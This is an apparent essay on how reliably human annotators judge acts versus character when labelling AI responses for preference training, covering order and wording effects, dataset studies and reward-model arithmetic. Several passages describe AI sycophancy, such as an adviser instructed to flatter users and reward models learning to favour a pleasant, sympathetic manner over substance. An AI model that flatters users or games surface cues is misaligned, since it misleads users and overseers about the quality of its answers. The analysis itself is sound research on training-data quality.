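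On a scale from 1 to 6, support for pressing the switch averaged 4.08 when that case came first and 2.68 when it came last. The effect size (d) is about 0.95, but with only 25 people in each group, the true effect could be less than half as large. The share who opposed pressing the switch rose from 32 to 68 percent, reversing the majority verdict. Support for the push averaged 2.16 in both groups.

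Wiegmann and colleagues suggest that condemning an act prompts people to look for a reason, such as a rule against killing the innocent, and then apply it to the next case. Approving of an act may not prompt the same search. The three intermediate versions probably strengthened the effect, because each case closely resembled the one before it.

Carrying a reason from one case to the next isn't necessarily a mistake. People who judged the push first may have found a good principle. People who judged the switch first might have wanted to revise their answer once they reached the push, but the software didn't let them go back. The experiment therefore shows that order affects verdicts, but not which order produces better ones.

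O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, found a similar asymmetry with 740 participants. On a nine-point scale from acceptable to unacceptable, participants rated pressing the switch about 1.0 point worse if they had already judged the push, but rated the push only about 0.4 points worse when it came first.

Expertise doesn't seem to reduce the effects of wording and order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They used trolley dilemmas and versions of the disease problem that most philosophers would recognize. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before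 answering.

The philosophers were as susceptible to order and framing as the other academics. The effects were no smaller among people who had to wait before answering, who said they were experts on these problems, or who said they already had a stable opinion. So a developer probably can't solve the problem by hiring ethicists or telling annotators to think carefully.

Shuffling the responses separately for each annotator turns an order effect from a shared bias into noise, which additional labels reduce. This works the same way for act and character questions, so even if order affected one much more than the other, that would be a weak reason to choose between them.

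### Wrong, forbidden or blameworthy

Question wording is harder to randomize, because a developer usually wants every annotator to answer the same question. To test how much the choice of moral term matters, O'Hara and colleagues assigned each participant one of four adjectives to use for 15 vignettes, and added the word "morally" for half the sample.

The average rating was 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". The choice of adjective accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, while the order of the trolley cases accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in judgments of those cases. Adding "morally" made people slightly more lenient, mainly about disgusting behavior such as eating sloppily.

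Preference data may be even less sensitive to these differences, because a term affects the label only if it changes how the two responses compare. If "blameworthy" lowers both ratings equally, the annotator will still choose the same response. One part of O'Hara and colleagues' data did show a change in how two actions compared. Among people who judged the switch first, those given the word "wrong" rated the push 2.6 points worse than the switch, while those given "blameworthy" rated it only 0.7 points worse. Each of these groups had only a few dozen people, and the larger gap reappeared with "morally blameworthy", so the result may well be a fluke.

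Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, are less willing to treat moral terms as interchangeable. They had 660 people each use six moral terms to judge small wrongs that would prevent greater harm. Participants judged an act more harshly when asked whether the agent should do it, or whether it was the best action, than when asked whether it was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable. The researchers suggest that people didn't want to look cold by endorsing the act outright, but didn't test this explanation.

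Changing the task can shift moral judgments more than changing the term used in the question. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that people's moral judgments can reverse completely from one task to another. Developers collect both ratings and direct comparisons, and the two may not rank responses in the same order.

An experiment on question wording by Liu and Liao (2019), in *Virtue and Moral Conduct*, can't show whether character judgments are more or less reliable than act judgments, because neither of its two questions concerns the agent's character. One asked, "Is it morally acceptable to perform the described action?" The English abstract says this question focuses on moral character, but it asks for an act judgment. The other asked participants whether they would perform the action themselves.

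Liu and Liao's study does show that asking people what they would do can produce different answers from asking what is morally acceptable. The 578 students in the first experiment rated the sacrifices an average of 3.35 out of 9 for moral acceptability, but 3.96 for their own willingness to carry them out. Liu and Liao report this as a d of 0.62, though the averages and standard deviations they give imply about 0.37. The gap between acceptability and willingness matters for instructions like OpenAI's rule for borderline cases, which asked for a personal preference, because that preference may differ from both an act judgment and a character judgment.

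### Cues about the person

Many of the cues that might distort character judgments are missing from the vignettes psychologists use. In *The Moral Psychology of Raceless Genderless Strangers*, Hester and Gray examined 52 common dilemmas. None gave the race of everyone involved, 6 percent gave everyone's gender, and 46 percent gave everyone's approximate age. In a second collection of 91 vignettes about moral violations, 56 percent gave everyone's gender and none gave everyone's race.

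In everyday life, people usually know something about the person they are judging, and Hester and Gray review evidence that this knowledge influences their judgments. People judge Black people more harshly than White people in criminal contexts. Men with more stereotypically African facial features receive harsher criminal sentences, whether they are Black or White. Clothing and height affect how competent and threatening someone seems.

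These findings mostly concern punishment or traits that aren't moral, so they are only indirect evidence about character judgments. Hester and Gray also describe a more relevant experiment, in which researchers divided four-year-olds into arbitrary "red" and "blue" groups. The children trusted unreliable adults from their own group more than reliable adults from the other one, despite having good evidence about who deserved their trust. Adults may be less swayed by group membership.

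When a vignette omits such details, they can't influence the ratings, so the experiment may understate how biased raters would be when judging real people. It may also overstate how much raters agree. Hester and Gray argue that participants imagine the missing details, and that American participants probably tend to imagine a White man. If everyone imagines a similar person, their ratings will match more closely than if the vignette described someone about whom they hold different stereotypes.

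This problem affects judgments of acts too, since most of these vignettes ask whether someone did the right thing. Hester and Gray's review gives no effect sizes to compare with the 0.50 for lives saved and lost. It supports the claim that irrelevant cues affect judgments of people, but not that they affect those judgments more than they affect judgments of acts.

An irrelevant cue can make character judgments look more reliable. Tsantani and colleagues' raters saw the same faces twice, so a face that biased a rater would probably have done so in the same direction both times, making the ratings more consistent. Changing the order of the cases between tests makes a rater who is biased by order look inconsistent, so a retest can reveal that bias.

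An AI assistant has no face, but its responses have a recognizable manner that annotators may like or dislike. The user's message can also reveal a name, a dialect or a political opinion. An annotator who dislikes the user might think a patient response shows poor judgment and a curt one shows integrity. To check for this, a developer could change the name in the request, keep the response the same and see whether the label changes.

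### When a cue is information

A change in judgment is a bias only if the detail that caused it has no bearing on the question. In Critcher and colleagues' experiment, how quickly a man decides to keep a wallet has little bearing on whether keeping it is wrong, but it may be good evidence about his motives. An annotator who reacts to speed would therefore be making a mistake when judging the act but using evidence properly when judging the man's character.

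| What changes | Relevant to whether the act was right? | Relevant to the agent's character? |
|---|---|---|
| Order in which the rater sees the cases | No | No |
| Researcher's wording of the same facts | No | No |
| Agent's race or face | No | No |
| Agent's decision speed | Usually not | Yes, if it reveals a motive |
| Agent's motive | Disputed | Yes |
| Whether a reckless act happens to cause harm | Disputed | Usually not |
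| Whether the act is legal | Disputed | Sometimes, if the agent knows the law |

Luck can legitimately affect judgments of an act even when it shouldn't affect judgments of character. O'Hara and colleagues included three vignettes about a drunk driver who ignores a stoplight. Among participants who read about the fatal accident first, the average rating was about 7.5 out of 9 when the driver killed a pedestrian, 7.3 when he narrowly missed one and 7.1 when nobody was there. Someone who thinks actual consequences determine whether an act is wrong could defend these differences. The same differences would be harder to defend in ratings of character, because the driver was equally reckless in all three cases.

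The effect of luck was small, but each participant rated all three cases in a row, which may have encouraged similar answers. O'Hara and colleagues also asked only about the driving, not the driver's character, so their results can't show whether luck would have affected a character judgment more or less.

The legal status of an act raises a similar problem within act judgments. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal described the same act as legal, as illegal with a four-year jail sentence, or without mentioning the law. Average disapproval on a seven-point scale was 3.35 when the act was legal, 3.90 when the law wasn't mentioned and 4.37 when the act was illegal. The effect was almost twice as large for "impermissible" as for the other terms, accounting for about 3 percent of the variation in ratings instead of 1.5 to 1.8 percent. (This difference wasn't significant when they analyzed the data by dilemma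 instead of by participant.)

People who react more strongly to the law when asked about permissibility may be using the word correctly. Whether something is permitted can depend on who has the authority to permit it, and the law is one such authority. Their reaction would be a strange reason to consider "impermissible" a less reliable term.

In general, the error is the difference between two shifts:

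error = observed shift − justified shift

If researchers reword a question without changing its meaning, the answers should stay the same, and any consistent change is an error. When they vary a person's motive or decision speed, someone has to decide how much the answers should change. In Schwartz and Inbar's second study, for example, Kyle's disapproval of littering changed ratings of his character more than twice as much as it changed ratings of the act. This could mean that the character judgments were more biased, or that Kyle's beliefs are better evidence about him than about littering.

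Wording effects are harder to interpret when annotators judge an AI response, because the assistant chose the words. Suppose two responses give a patient the same odds for an operation, but one says that 90 percent of patients survive and the other says that 10 percent die. An annotator should rate them equally accurate but can reasonably find one more compassionate, since the choice of words is part of how the assistant treated the patient. McDonald and colleagues acknowledge a related objection, that supposedly equivalent frames sometimes convey different information.

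Character labels are harder to audit than act labels when only the tone of a response changes. A developer can often treat a change in act labels as a fault, but if character labels change, the annotators may have noticed something real about how the assistant treats people, or they may have been misled by a pleasant manner.

### The same change under both questions

A fair comparison has to measure how far each kind of judgment shifts in response to a change that is irrelevant to both. Of the experiments described so far, only Kim and colleagues' comes close. In that experiment, the order of two motives affected ratings of the act and the person about equally, but ratings of named traits such as honesty may shift by a different amount.

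The 0.50 in the meta-analysis therefore has no counterpart for character, and it isn't evidence for or against replacing act questions. Irrelevant details might affect character judgments more, because those judgments require an extra inference that the details can also influence. But act judgments seem to depend more on harm, so they might be more sensitive to whether an outcome is described as lives lost or lives saved.

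The disease problem could be adapted to test this. Everyone would read about an official who chooses the certain program, but some would see its outcome described as lives saved and others as deaths. Half of each group would rate how right the choice was, and the other half would rate how compassionate the official is, using the same scale. Researchers would then compare the size of the framing effect on the two judgments.

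Measuring such a difference takes many participants. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 between the two values of d, researchers would need about 780 people in each of the four groups, or more than 3,100 in total, if each person gave one rating. They would need fewer people if everyone rated several cases, but participants would then be more likely to notice what the experiment was about.

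## Moral and character labels already collected for AI

AI researchers have collected many labels about acts and a fair number about traits. Few set out to compare the two kinds of label, but many of their annotators judged real AI output, which is much closer to what a developer needs judged than trolley problems are.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues place annotators' answers on a spectrum by how much each reveals about the annotator's values. Non-attitudes reveal nothing, because the annotator has no opinion and answers only because someone asked. Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, reveal a little, and genuine preferences reveal the most. Ghafouri and colleagues treat measurement artifacts, such as a score from someone who misread the task, as a fault in how the question was asked.

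To tell these apart, they propose retesting, changing wording and order, and comparing several items about the same value. They looked for repeated and reworded items in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored responses from AI models, and in PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful users' prompts were from 0 to 100.

Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave the same exchange two scores at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. The classification is partly a judgment call, since the researchers had to infer from the content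 of each exchange whether anyone could have had a real opinion about it.

Their estimates of how often annotators are inconsistent call for some caution. In PRISM, 20 percent of near-identical pairs received scores at least 15 points apart, yet the average gap over all pairs was supposedly 23.7 points. Even if every other pair differed by almost 15 points, the inconsistent fifth would have to differ by nearly 60 on average, which is hard to square with the 35 points above. The 36 percent figure for PluriHarms includes pairs in which one prompt really is more harmful. The cleanest result comes from 281 comparisons of prompts with the same meaning, where the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 percent of cases and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5 percent. One annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

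Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of the prompts in PluriHarms. According to the paper's abstract, this filtering also moves average ratings by over 13 points, but in the analysis, 13.19 points is the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If both halves rated the same prompts, dropping the less consistent half would move the average by about 6.6 points.

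Ghafouri and colleagues stress that the inconsistent annotators were also more lenient, so their inconsistency isn't symmetrical noise. Part of this pattern may be arithmetical. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so severe raters can look reliable for that reason alone. Some majorities are also so narrow that removing annotators at random would flip them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether filtering annotators would produce a better reward model. Screening people in advance looks unpromising, since demographic, political and psychological characteristics predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

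Neither dataset has character labels, so neither can show whether people would contradict themselves less when judging traits. Asking about character probably wouldn't help with the worst cases, though, because someone with no opinion about two greetings won't form one when asked which shows more integrity.

### Acts and traits in the ETHICS dataset

ETHICS is a rare dataset with labels for both character and right action. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) to test whether language models could predict widely shared moral judgments. It has over 130,000 items, and paid online workers supplied most of the judgments.

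The commonsense items are mostly short first-person stories, and the label records whether the narrator did something clearly wrong. For instance, painting a room with Alex's blood is labeled wrong, while painting it with Alex's favorite paint is not. The longer stories come from the "Am I the Asshole?" forum. The justice labels record whether someone's reason for treating a person differently, or for deserving something, is reasonable. The duty labels record whether an excuse justifies not doing what was requested, or whether a duty belongs to a role, such as a mechanic's duty not to mind getting dirty. For these three kinds of item, the team's basic filter required four out of five raters to agree on the label.

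A virtue item pairs a short scenario with a trait, and the label records whether the person in the scenario shows that trait. Each scenario appears with one trait that fits and four that don't. In one scenario, James likes to hold tea parties with his dolls, and the five traits are "delicate", "boastful", "modest", "tough" and "apathetic". The team kept a virtue item only if all three raters agreed.

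Unanimity sounds like the stricter filter, but it was probably easier to pass. Most of the wrong traits were random words from the list, and few people would argue that a tea party with dolls is boastful. The lopsided ratio of wrong traits to right ones also helps. Suppose raters guess blindly, but know that only one trait in five fits and say "doesn't fit" 80 percent of the time. All three will agree on

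0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52

or 52 percent of items. If five raters toss fair coins over whether an act is acceptable, at least four of them will agree on only 12/32, or 37.5 percent, of items.

The agreement in ETHICS isn't evidence of reliability, because its creators removed the items on which people disagreed. The virtue items also leave out the hard part of labeling character. Annotators only had to judge whether a word such as "apathetic" describes a scenario such as a tea party, whereas an annotator comparing two replies to the bookkeeper has to decide which of two plausible candidates is more honest.

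Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as philosophers, found other problems in *Is ETHICS about ethics?* when they relabeled 100 random prompts from each of the three categories that are based on a moral theory. They disagreed with 19 percent of the utilitarianism labels, which record which of two situations is more pleasant. They could answer 18 percent of the duty prompts just by knowing what is physically impossible, and 8 percent of the duty prompts lacked context. Their summary of the most common errors gives no rate for the virtue items. They object that spotting a trait doesn't test virtue ethics, since every major moral theory has room for traits. That matters if someone wants to know which theory a model follows, but the labels are still character judgments.

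### The same recipe in Japanese

A better comparison is *JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025), a Japanese dataset of about 78,000 items built using the ETHICS method. Workers wrote and labeled each item, and three or four other workers checked the label. Takeshita and Rzepka report kappa for this checking stage, before dropping the items that split the raters.

| What workers checked | Number of items | Kappa |
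|---|---|---|
| Whether a duty belongs to a role | 4,940 | 0.78 |
| Whether a reason justifies special treatment | 5,260 | 0.78 |
| Whether an action is acceptable | 19,963 | 0.74 |
| Whether an excuse overrides a request | 3,008 | 0.61 |
| Whether someone deserves something | 5,276 | 0.61 |
| Whether an action shows a trait | 19,920 | 0.59 |
| Which situation brings more happiness | 19,529 | 0.18 |

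One project collected both kinds of label on the same crowdsourcing site with the same procedure, and workers agreed less about traits than about whether actions were acceptable. This counts mildly against character labels. The difference is small in practice. Using kappa in place of r in the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.80 requires three raters for the trait question and two for the acceptability question.

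However, the comparison is only partly matched, because each question used different sentences. Workers may also have disagreed about what some trait words mean. For example, they had to judge whether walking past an injured cat shows humility, a trait that doesn't clearly apply whether or not leaving the cat is acceptable. A matched comparison would use the same sentence for both questions, asking some workers whether leaving the cat was acceptable and others whether it was compassionate. Workers also saw a proposed label before they answered, which probably raised agreement on every question.

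Models have long scored worse on virtue items than on commonsense ones, but much of the gap comes from the scoring. In Takeshita and Rzepka's test, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 94 percent on commonsense items and 44.5 percent on virtue. It got credit for a virtue scenario only if it judged all five traits correctly. If its errors were independent, it got about 85 percent of individual traits right. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and the scores in the original ETHICS paper are older still, so none of these results measure what current models can do.

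In *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023) tested GPT-4 with two questions about the same set of longer forum stories. The first was whether a normal American would consider the writer an "asshole", and the second was whether the writer did the right thing. GPT-4's answers matched the dataset's labels 60 percent of the time on the first question and 78 percent on the second, even though the labels came from a forum where people ask the first. With the insult in the prompt, the model did much worse on writers whom the forum had condemned, so it may have been avoiding the word.

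On short stories, changing the question about the act from whether it was "acceptable" to whether it was "the right thing" lowered the match from 95 to 78 percent. Each test used about 50 stories, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. But rewording the question about the act apparently mattered about as much as switching from judging the person to judging the act.

### Traits and rules in assistants' responses

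The people in ETHICS are fictional humans. Several more recent studies asked raters about text written by AI systems.

A broad preference question makes a sensible baseline. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators compared each of 175 pairs of dialogues for overall satisfaction. They agreed on 47 percent of the pairs (kappa 0.19), or 65 percent when ties were excluded (kappa 0.30).

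Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, instead had 151 people rate responses from 25 models on specific traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness (roughly, caution), boldness and verbosity, each on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlations for single responses ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. Only deference and guardedness are close to moral traits, and even they describe manner more than virtue. Still, the result suggests that asking about a specific trait doesn't guarantee much agreement among raters.

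Contreras's data also bear on the situationists' worry that a trait someone shows in one place may not carry over to another. Each model received a median of 37 ratings, spread over different prompts. For guardedness, the most reliable trait, the average of a model's ratings had a reliability of 0.62. Running Spearman–Brown backwards gives the reliability of one rating:

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R) = 0.62 / (37 − 36 × 0.62) = 0.04

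So one rating of one response was almost no evidence of how cautious that model was compared with the others. It would take about 90 ratings to reach 0.80. The calculation is rough, and the problem looks worse than it would if every model had answered the same request. But raters can evidently agree moderately well on whether a response seems cautious without learning much about the model that wrote it.

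The models' self-descriptions are a poor substitute for human ratings of their behavior. They were very consistent, but their correlation with those ratings averaged only 0.09.

Other studies report much higher agreement about traits. In *Artificial Impressions* (2025), annotators chose the warmer or more competent of two messages on a four-point scale, and their agreement ranged from substantial to nearly perfect. The researchers knew in advance which traits each message was supposed to express, so many of the pairs probably had a clear answer. They also told annotators to judge how other people would see the messages, and two annotators who disagree about warmth may still agree about what most people would say.

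In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two people judged which text in each of 30 pairs was more evil. One agreed with an AI judge on 28 pairs and the other on 29. Every pair had one text the AI judge had scored below 20 for evil and one it had scored above 70. This is a reasonable check that the AI judge works at a basic level, but a developer choosing between two polite email drafts will rarely see such a large difference.

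*Not What, But How* (Pawar, Masud and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing trait labels with rule labels on AI output. An AI judge labeled responses for human-like cues, such as empathy and validation of the user's feelings, and for whether they followed four rules of good conversation, such as staying relevant. For each set of labels, two annotators checked whether the labels on 150 responses were correct.

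The measure was positive agreement, which ignores cases where both annotators reject the label. Agreement was 0.98 for validation and 0.99 for empathy, against 0.80 to 0.95 for the rules. Chance inflates this measure, like raw agreement, when most labels are correct, but a gap remains after correcting for this. Kappa, estimated from the published percentages, is roughly 0.85 for validation and 0.5 for relevance, the rule with the lowest agreement. So this study favors the trait-like question, although the rules weren't moral ones and seeing the judge's answer first may have swayed both annotators.

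*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns an assistant's character into a list of forbidden acts. To measure whether assistants encourage unhealthy attachment, the researchers wrote rules against unsolicited praise, going along with a user's false claims, pretending to have a body or a past, and several other habits. They tested 26 models with 3,147 yes-or-no checks. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses, and the ranking of the models hardly changed when GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them instead (the rank correlations were at least 0.96). But a ranking averages over thousands of checks, so the judges could disagree about many individual responses and still rank the models alike.

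These rules would sometimes conflict with a trait label. One forbids an assistant to present itself as having feelings. If a user describes a bereavement and the assistant replies that the news makes it sad, an annotator rating warmth may well raise the response's score, while one applying Huang and colleagues' rules must lower it.

| Question | Source | Task | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
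| Overall satisfaction | *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Choose between two dialogues or call a tie | 2 people per pair | Kappa 0.19 (0.30 without ties) |
| Acceptable action | Takeshita and Rzepka | Check a yes-or-no label | 3 or 4 people | Kappa 0.74 |
| Trait shown by an action | Takeshita and Rzepka | Check a yes-or-no label | 3 or 4 people | Kappa 0.59 |
| Five traits of a response | Contreras | Rate from 1 to 5 | Usually at least 2 people per response | Intraclass correlation 0.18 to 0.43 |
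| Warmth or competence | *Artificial Impressions* | Compare two messages on a four-point scale | Several people | Substantial to nearly perfect kappa |
| Evil | *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* | Compare two texts that an AI judge scored far apart | 2 people | 93 to 97 percent with the AI judge |
| Empathy and validation | Pawar and colleagues | Check an AI judge's yes-or-no label | 2 people | Positive agreement 0.98 to 0.99 |
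| Rules of conversation | Pawar and colleagues | Check an AI judge's yes-or-no label | 2 people | Positive agreement 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Broken rules on attachment | Huang and colleagues | Answer yes or no for each rule | 3 AI judges | Rank correlation of models at least 0.96 |

Agreement in this table is highest for traits such as evil and empathy, but the rows differ in material, task and statistic as well as in the question, and any of those could produce the gaps. In the satisfaction study, the choice of pairs changed the agreement rate even though the question stayed the same. Human annotators agreed with two AI judges on 76 percent of the pairs without ties, and on 83 percent once the researchers also left out pairs on which the two judges disagreed with each other.

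Only two of these projects asked both kinds of question using the same procedure, and their results conflict. Takeshita and Rzepka's workers agreed less about traits, while Pawar and colleagues' annotators agreed more about trait-like cues. The existing datasets therefore give developers no good reason to expect that switching to character questions would make labels more or less reliable.

### Length, style and flattery

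Reliable labels can still reward the wrong thing. Contreras found that three AI judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, against 0.44 for the human ratings. Contreras used "verbosity" to mean unnecessary padding, such as disclaimers and preambles, so a judge that mostly tracks length is measuring something simpler. Having several AI judges vote wouldn't fix this if they all make the same mistake. Across the five traits, human and AI ratings correlated at 0.51 on average, so people and AI judges may be responding partly to different things.

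Style is harder to separate from character than from correctness. *Artificial Impressions* told annotators that warmth goes with being good-natured, trustworthy, friendly and sincere. A single warmth label can't separate friendliness from trustworthiness or sincerity when a chatty message misleads the reader. Even if annotators rated honesty separately, the message's friendly tone could still raise their ratings through the halo effect.

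In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make economic and moral choices, some of them after talking to an AI adviser. The ordinary adviser was already 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the user's first inclination than one that opposed it. When the researchers instructed the adviser to be more sycophantic, this gap widened to 59 points. Users found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

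So people don't always reward more flattery. But the experiment compared a flattering adviser with a more flattering one, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near the level of flattery users like best. The experiment therefore can't show that users would prefer an adviser that didn't flatter them at all. The participants were also receiving advice about their own decisions, whereas an annotator usually reads someone else's conversation and may find flattery easier to dislike when it isn't aimed at them.

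Conlon and Schwardmann also had AI models rate the conversations for flattery and agreeableness, and the models' ratings correlated strongly with those of research assistants. This suggests that people can recognize sycophancy when asked to look for it. Asking annotators directly about flattery may work better than relying on them to penalize it when they choose the response they prefer.

### Whether people think an assistant has a character

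*Artificial virtue* (2020), by Gamez, Shank and colleagues, reports an experiment in which people attributed virtue and vice to an AI, but less strongly than to a human. Participants were given a description of a human or an AI that behaved well or badly in matters of truth, justice, fear, wealth and honor, and rated how virtuous or vicious the agent was. Some annotators may still think it makes no sense to call software honest or kind.

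A similar weakening occurs when AI helps a person write. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), participants thought that an apology revealed less about the sender's warmth, and an angry message less about the sender's coldness, when the message carried an AI label. These judgments were about the human sender, so they are only indirect evidence of how people see an AI assistant.

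If annotators discount an assistant's words in the same way, their labels could become less reliable even if they are just as careful. In the earlier example, differences between responses contribute a variance of 4 and everything else contributes 6, so the intraclass correlation is 0.4. If annotators see each difference as half as large, the first variance falls to 1, because variance depends on the square of the differences, and the intraclass correlation falls to 1/(1 + 6), or about 0.14. The drop would be smaller if the discount also shrank the disagreements between raters.

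People don't always discount AI text, especially when they don't know where it came from. According to PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, participants who compared unlabeled answers to moral questions rated the AI's answers as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent than the human ones. Once told that one answer in each pair came from a computer, they identified it about 80 percent of the time. In Google DeepMind's *A moral Turing test* (2026), by contrast, participants rated how far they agreed with justifications for moral and other choices, and showed no overall preference. The materials differ, so this doesn't show that AI does better on character than on substance, but the high ratings for virtue may partly reflect good prose.

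Competence can have the same effect. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* describes earlier work in which people judged wrongdoers to be less competent, even while saying that morality should be irrelevant to job performance. The paper's own nine experiments, with 3,895 participants, reverse the question and test whether an AI system's apparent intelligence affects how moral it seems. An annotator who infers morality from intelligence will overrate the integrity of a clever answer. That would be a serious mistake, because a more capable system isn't necessarily better behaved.

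People may also judge one assistant by what others have done. Participants in *The AI Double Standard* (2024) read about a chatbot or a human assistant that did something immoral or neutral at work, then rated both the assistant and its whole group. The subtitle summarizes the result as "Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One". An annotator who has just read about a chatbot's misconduct may therefore trust another AI's response less, even if nothing is wrong with it. Such news reaches many annotators at once, so it could produce a shared bias.

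Tone doesn't have a fixed meaning either. In *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) reports a study by Zhang and Zhao in which trust depended on how well a chatbot's style suited the seriousness of the situation and the choice it recommended. A cheerful reply might increase trust in an assistant when the user has burned dinner but reduce it when the user has lost a job.

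Going back to questions about acts wouldn't avoid these complications, because people don't apply a settled standard to what AI does either. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews experiments with conflicting results. In one, people blamed a human and an AI-driven robot about equally. In another, they blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both made a mistake, and in a third they blamed automated drivers more. In the first study of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants judged an AI system more harshly than its user for the same bad outcome, and rated it more causally responsible and better able to foresee the outcome.

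Annotators may also disagree about what kind of thing an assistant is. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports ratings of 14 kinds of AI. The more a system seemed able to think and act for itself, the more people treated it as a moral agent, but this link was weaker for AI than for other entities. An annotator who sees an assistant as an agent and one who sees it as a tool may answer "how honest is it?" differently after reading the same words. They could still agree that the email it wrote would mislead the bookkeeper's employer.

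These experiments mostly compare average ratings, which can't show whether raters agree as much about an AI's character as about a person's. To find out, researchers could show all raters the same replies, tell half of them that a person wrote the replies and the other half that an AI did, and compare agreement within each group.

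## How character labels would change the training signal

None of these datasets shows what a model would learn if character labels replaced act labels, but much of the answer follows from how reward models work. The bookkeeper's request illustrates this.

Response A coldly refuses to write the lie, while Response B kindly writes a softened version of it. An annotator deciding which response was right has to compare the email with what the bookkeeper said happened, while one judging character will also look at the sympathy, the patience and the advice to own up. Suppose 80 percent choose A on the act question and 80 percent choose B on the character question (invented figures). A reward model trained on the act labels will score A about 1.4 higher than B, and training on the character labels instead will reverse that gap.

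The reward model is trained only on which response won each pair, so it learns features of the text that predict the winner. After many pairs like this one, a high score means roughly that annotators would think a good person wrote the response. Sympathetic phrases will raise the score whether or not the rest of the response deserves it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, show how far the assistant would then shift towards high-scoring responses if training reached its ideal end point. Combined with the Bradley–Terry model, their result means that the odds of one response over another change by a factor of

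exp(score gap / β) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where p is the share of annotators who prefer the response, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With p = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the factor is 16, so an assistant that used to write A and B equally often would now write B 16 times as often as A. Small biases grow too. If an irrelevant cue raises p from 0.50 to 0.53 and β is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

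### Noise against shared bias

A question can produce more consistent labels that still train a worse model. For example, suppose one response in each pair is better by the developer's standard, regardless of which question the annotators answer. The numbers in this example are invented.

When asked about the act, each annotator picks the better response 65 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When asked about character, each annotator is right 85 percent of the time on four fifths of the pairs. On the remaining fifth, the worse response has a pleasant manner that misleads most people, so each annotator is right only 25 percent of the time. The accuracy of a single character label is

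0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.73

or 73 percent, compared with 65 percent for an act label. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement on the act question is

0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545

and on the character question it is

0.8 × (0.85² + 0.15²) + 0.2 × (0.25² + 0.75²) = 0.721

Character labels therefore win on both accuracy (73 percent against 65) and agreement (72.1 percent against 54.5). But majority votes tell a different story:

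| Annotators per pair | Act labels correct | Character labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 73.0% |
| 3 | 71.8% | 78.3% |
| 5 | 76.5% | 79.9% |
| 7 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 9 | 82.8% | 80.5% |
| 25 | 94.0% | 80.1% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

Act labels become more accurate than character labels between seven and nine annotators. Adding more annotators then makes character labels slightly less accurate, because the extra votes make the wrong verdict more likely on the misleading pairs. With enough annotators, accuracy approaches the share of pairs on which most people are right.

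This problem does not show up in the usual reliability statistics. If annotators choose each option equally often, the agreement rates correspond to kappas of 0.09 for the act question and 0.44 for the character question. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.80 would then require 41 annotators for the act question but only about five for the character question.

Developers seldom buy nine labels for one pair, but a reward model can recover from a lot of random error even with one label per pair (the top row), because it also averages over similar pairs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the training labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known winners. Average accuracy was 80 percent with a quarter of the labels random and 76 percent with half of them random. It fell to 53 percent, close to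 guessing, only when all the labels were random.

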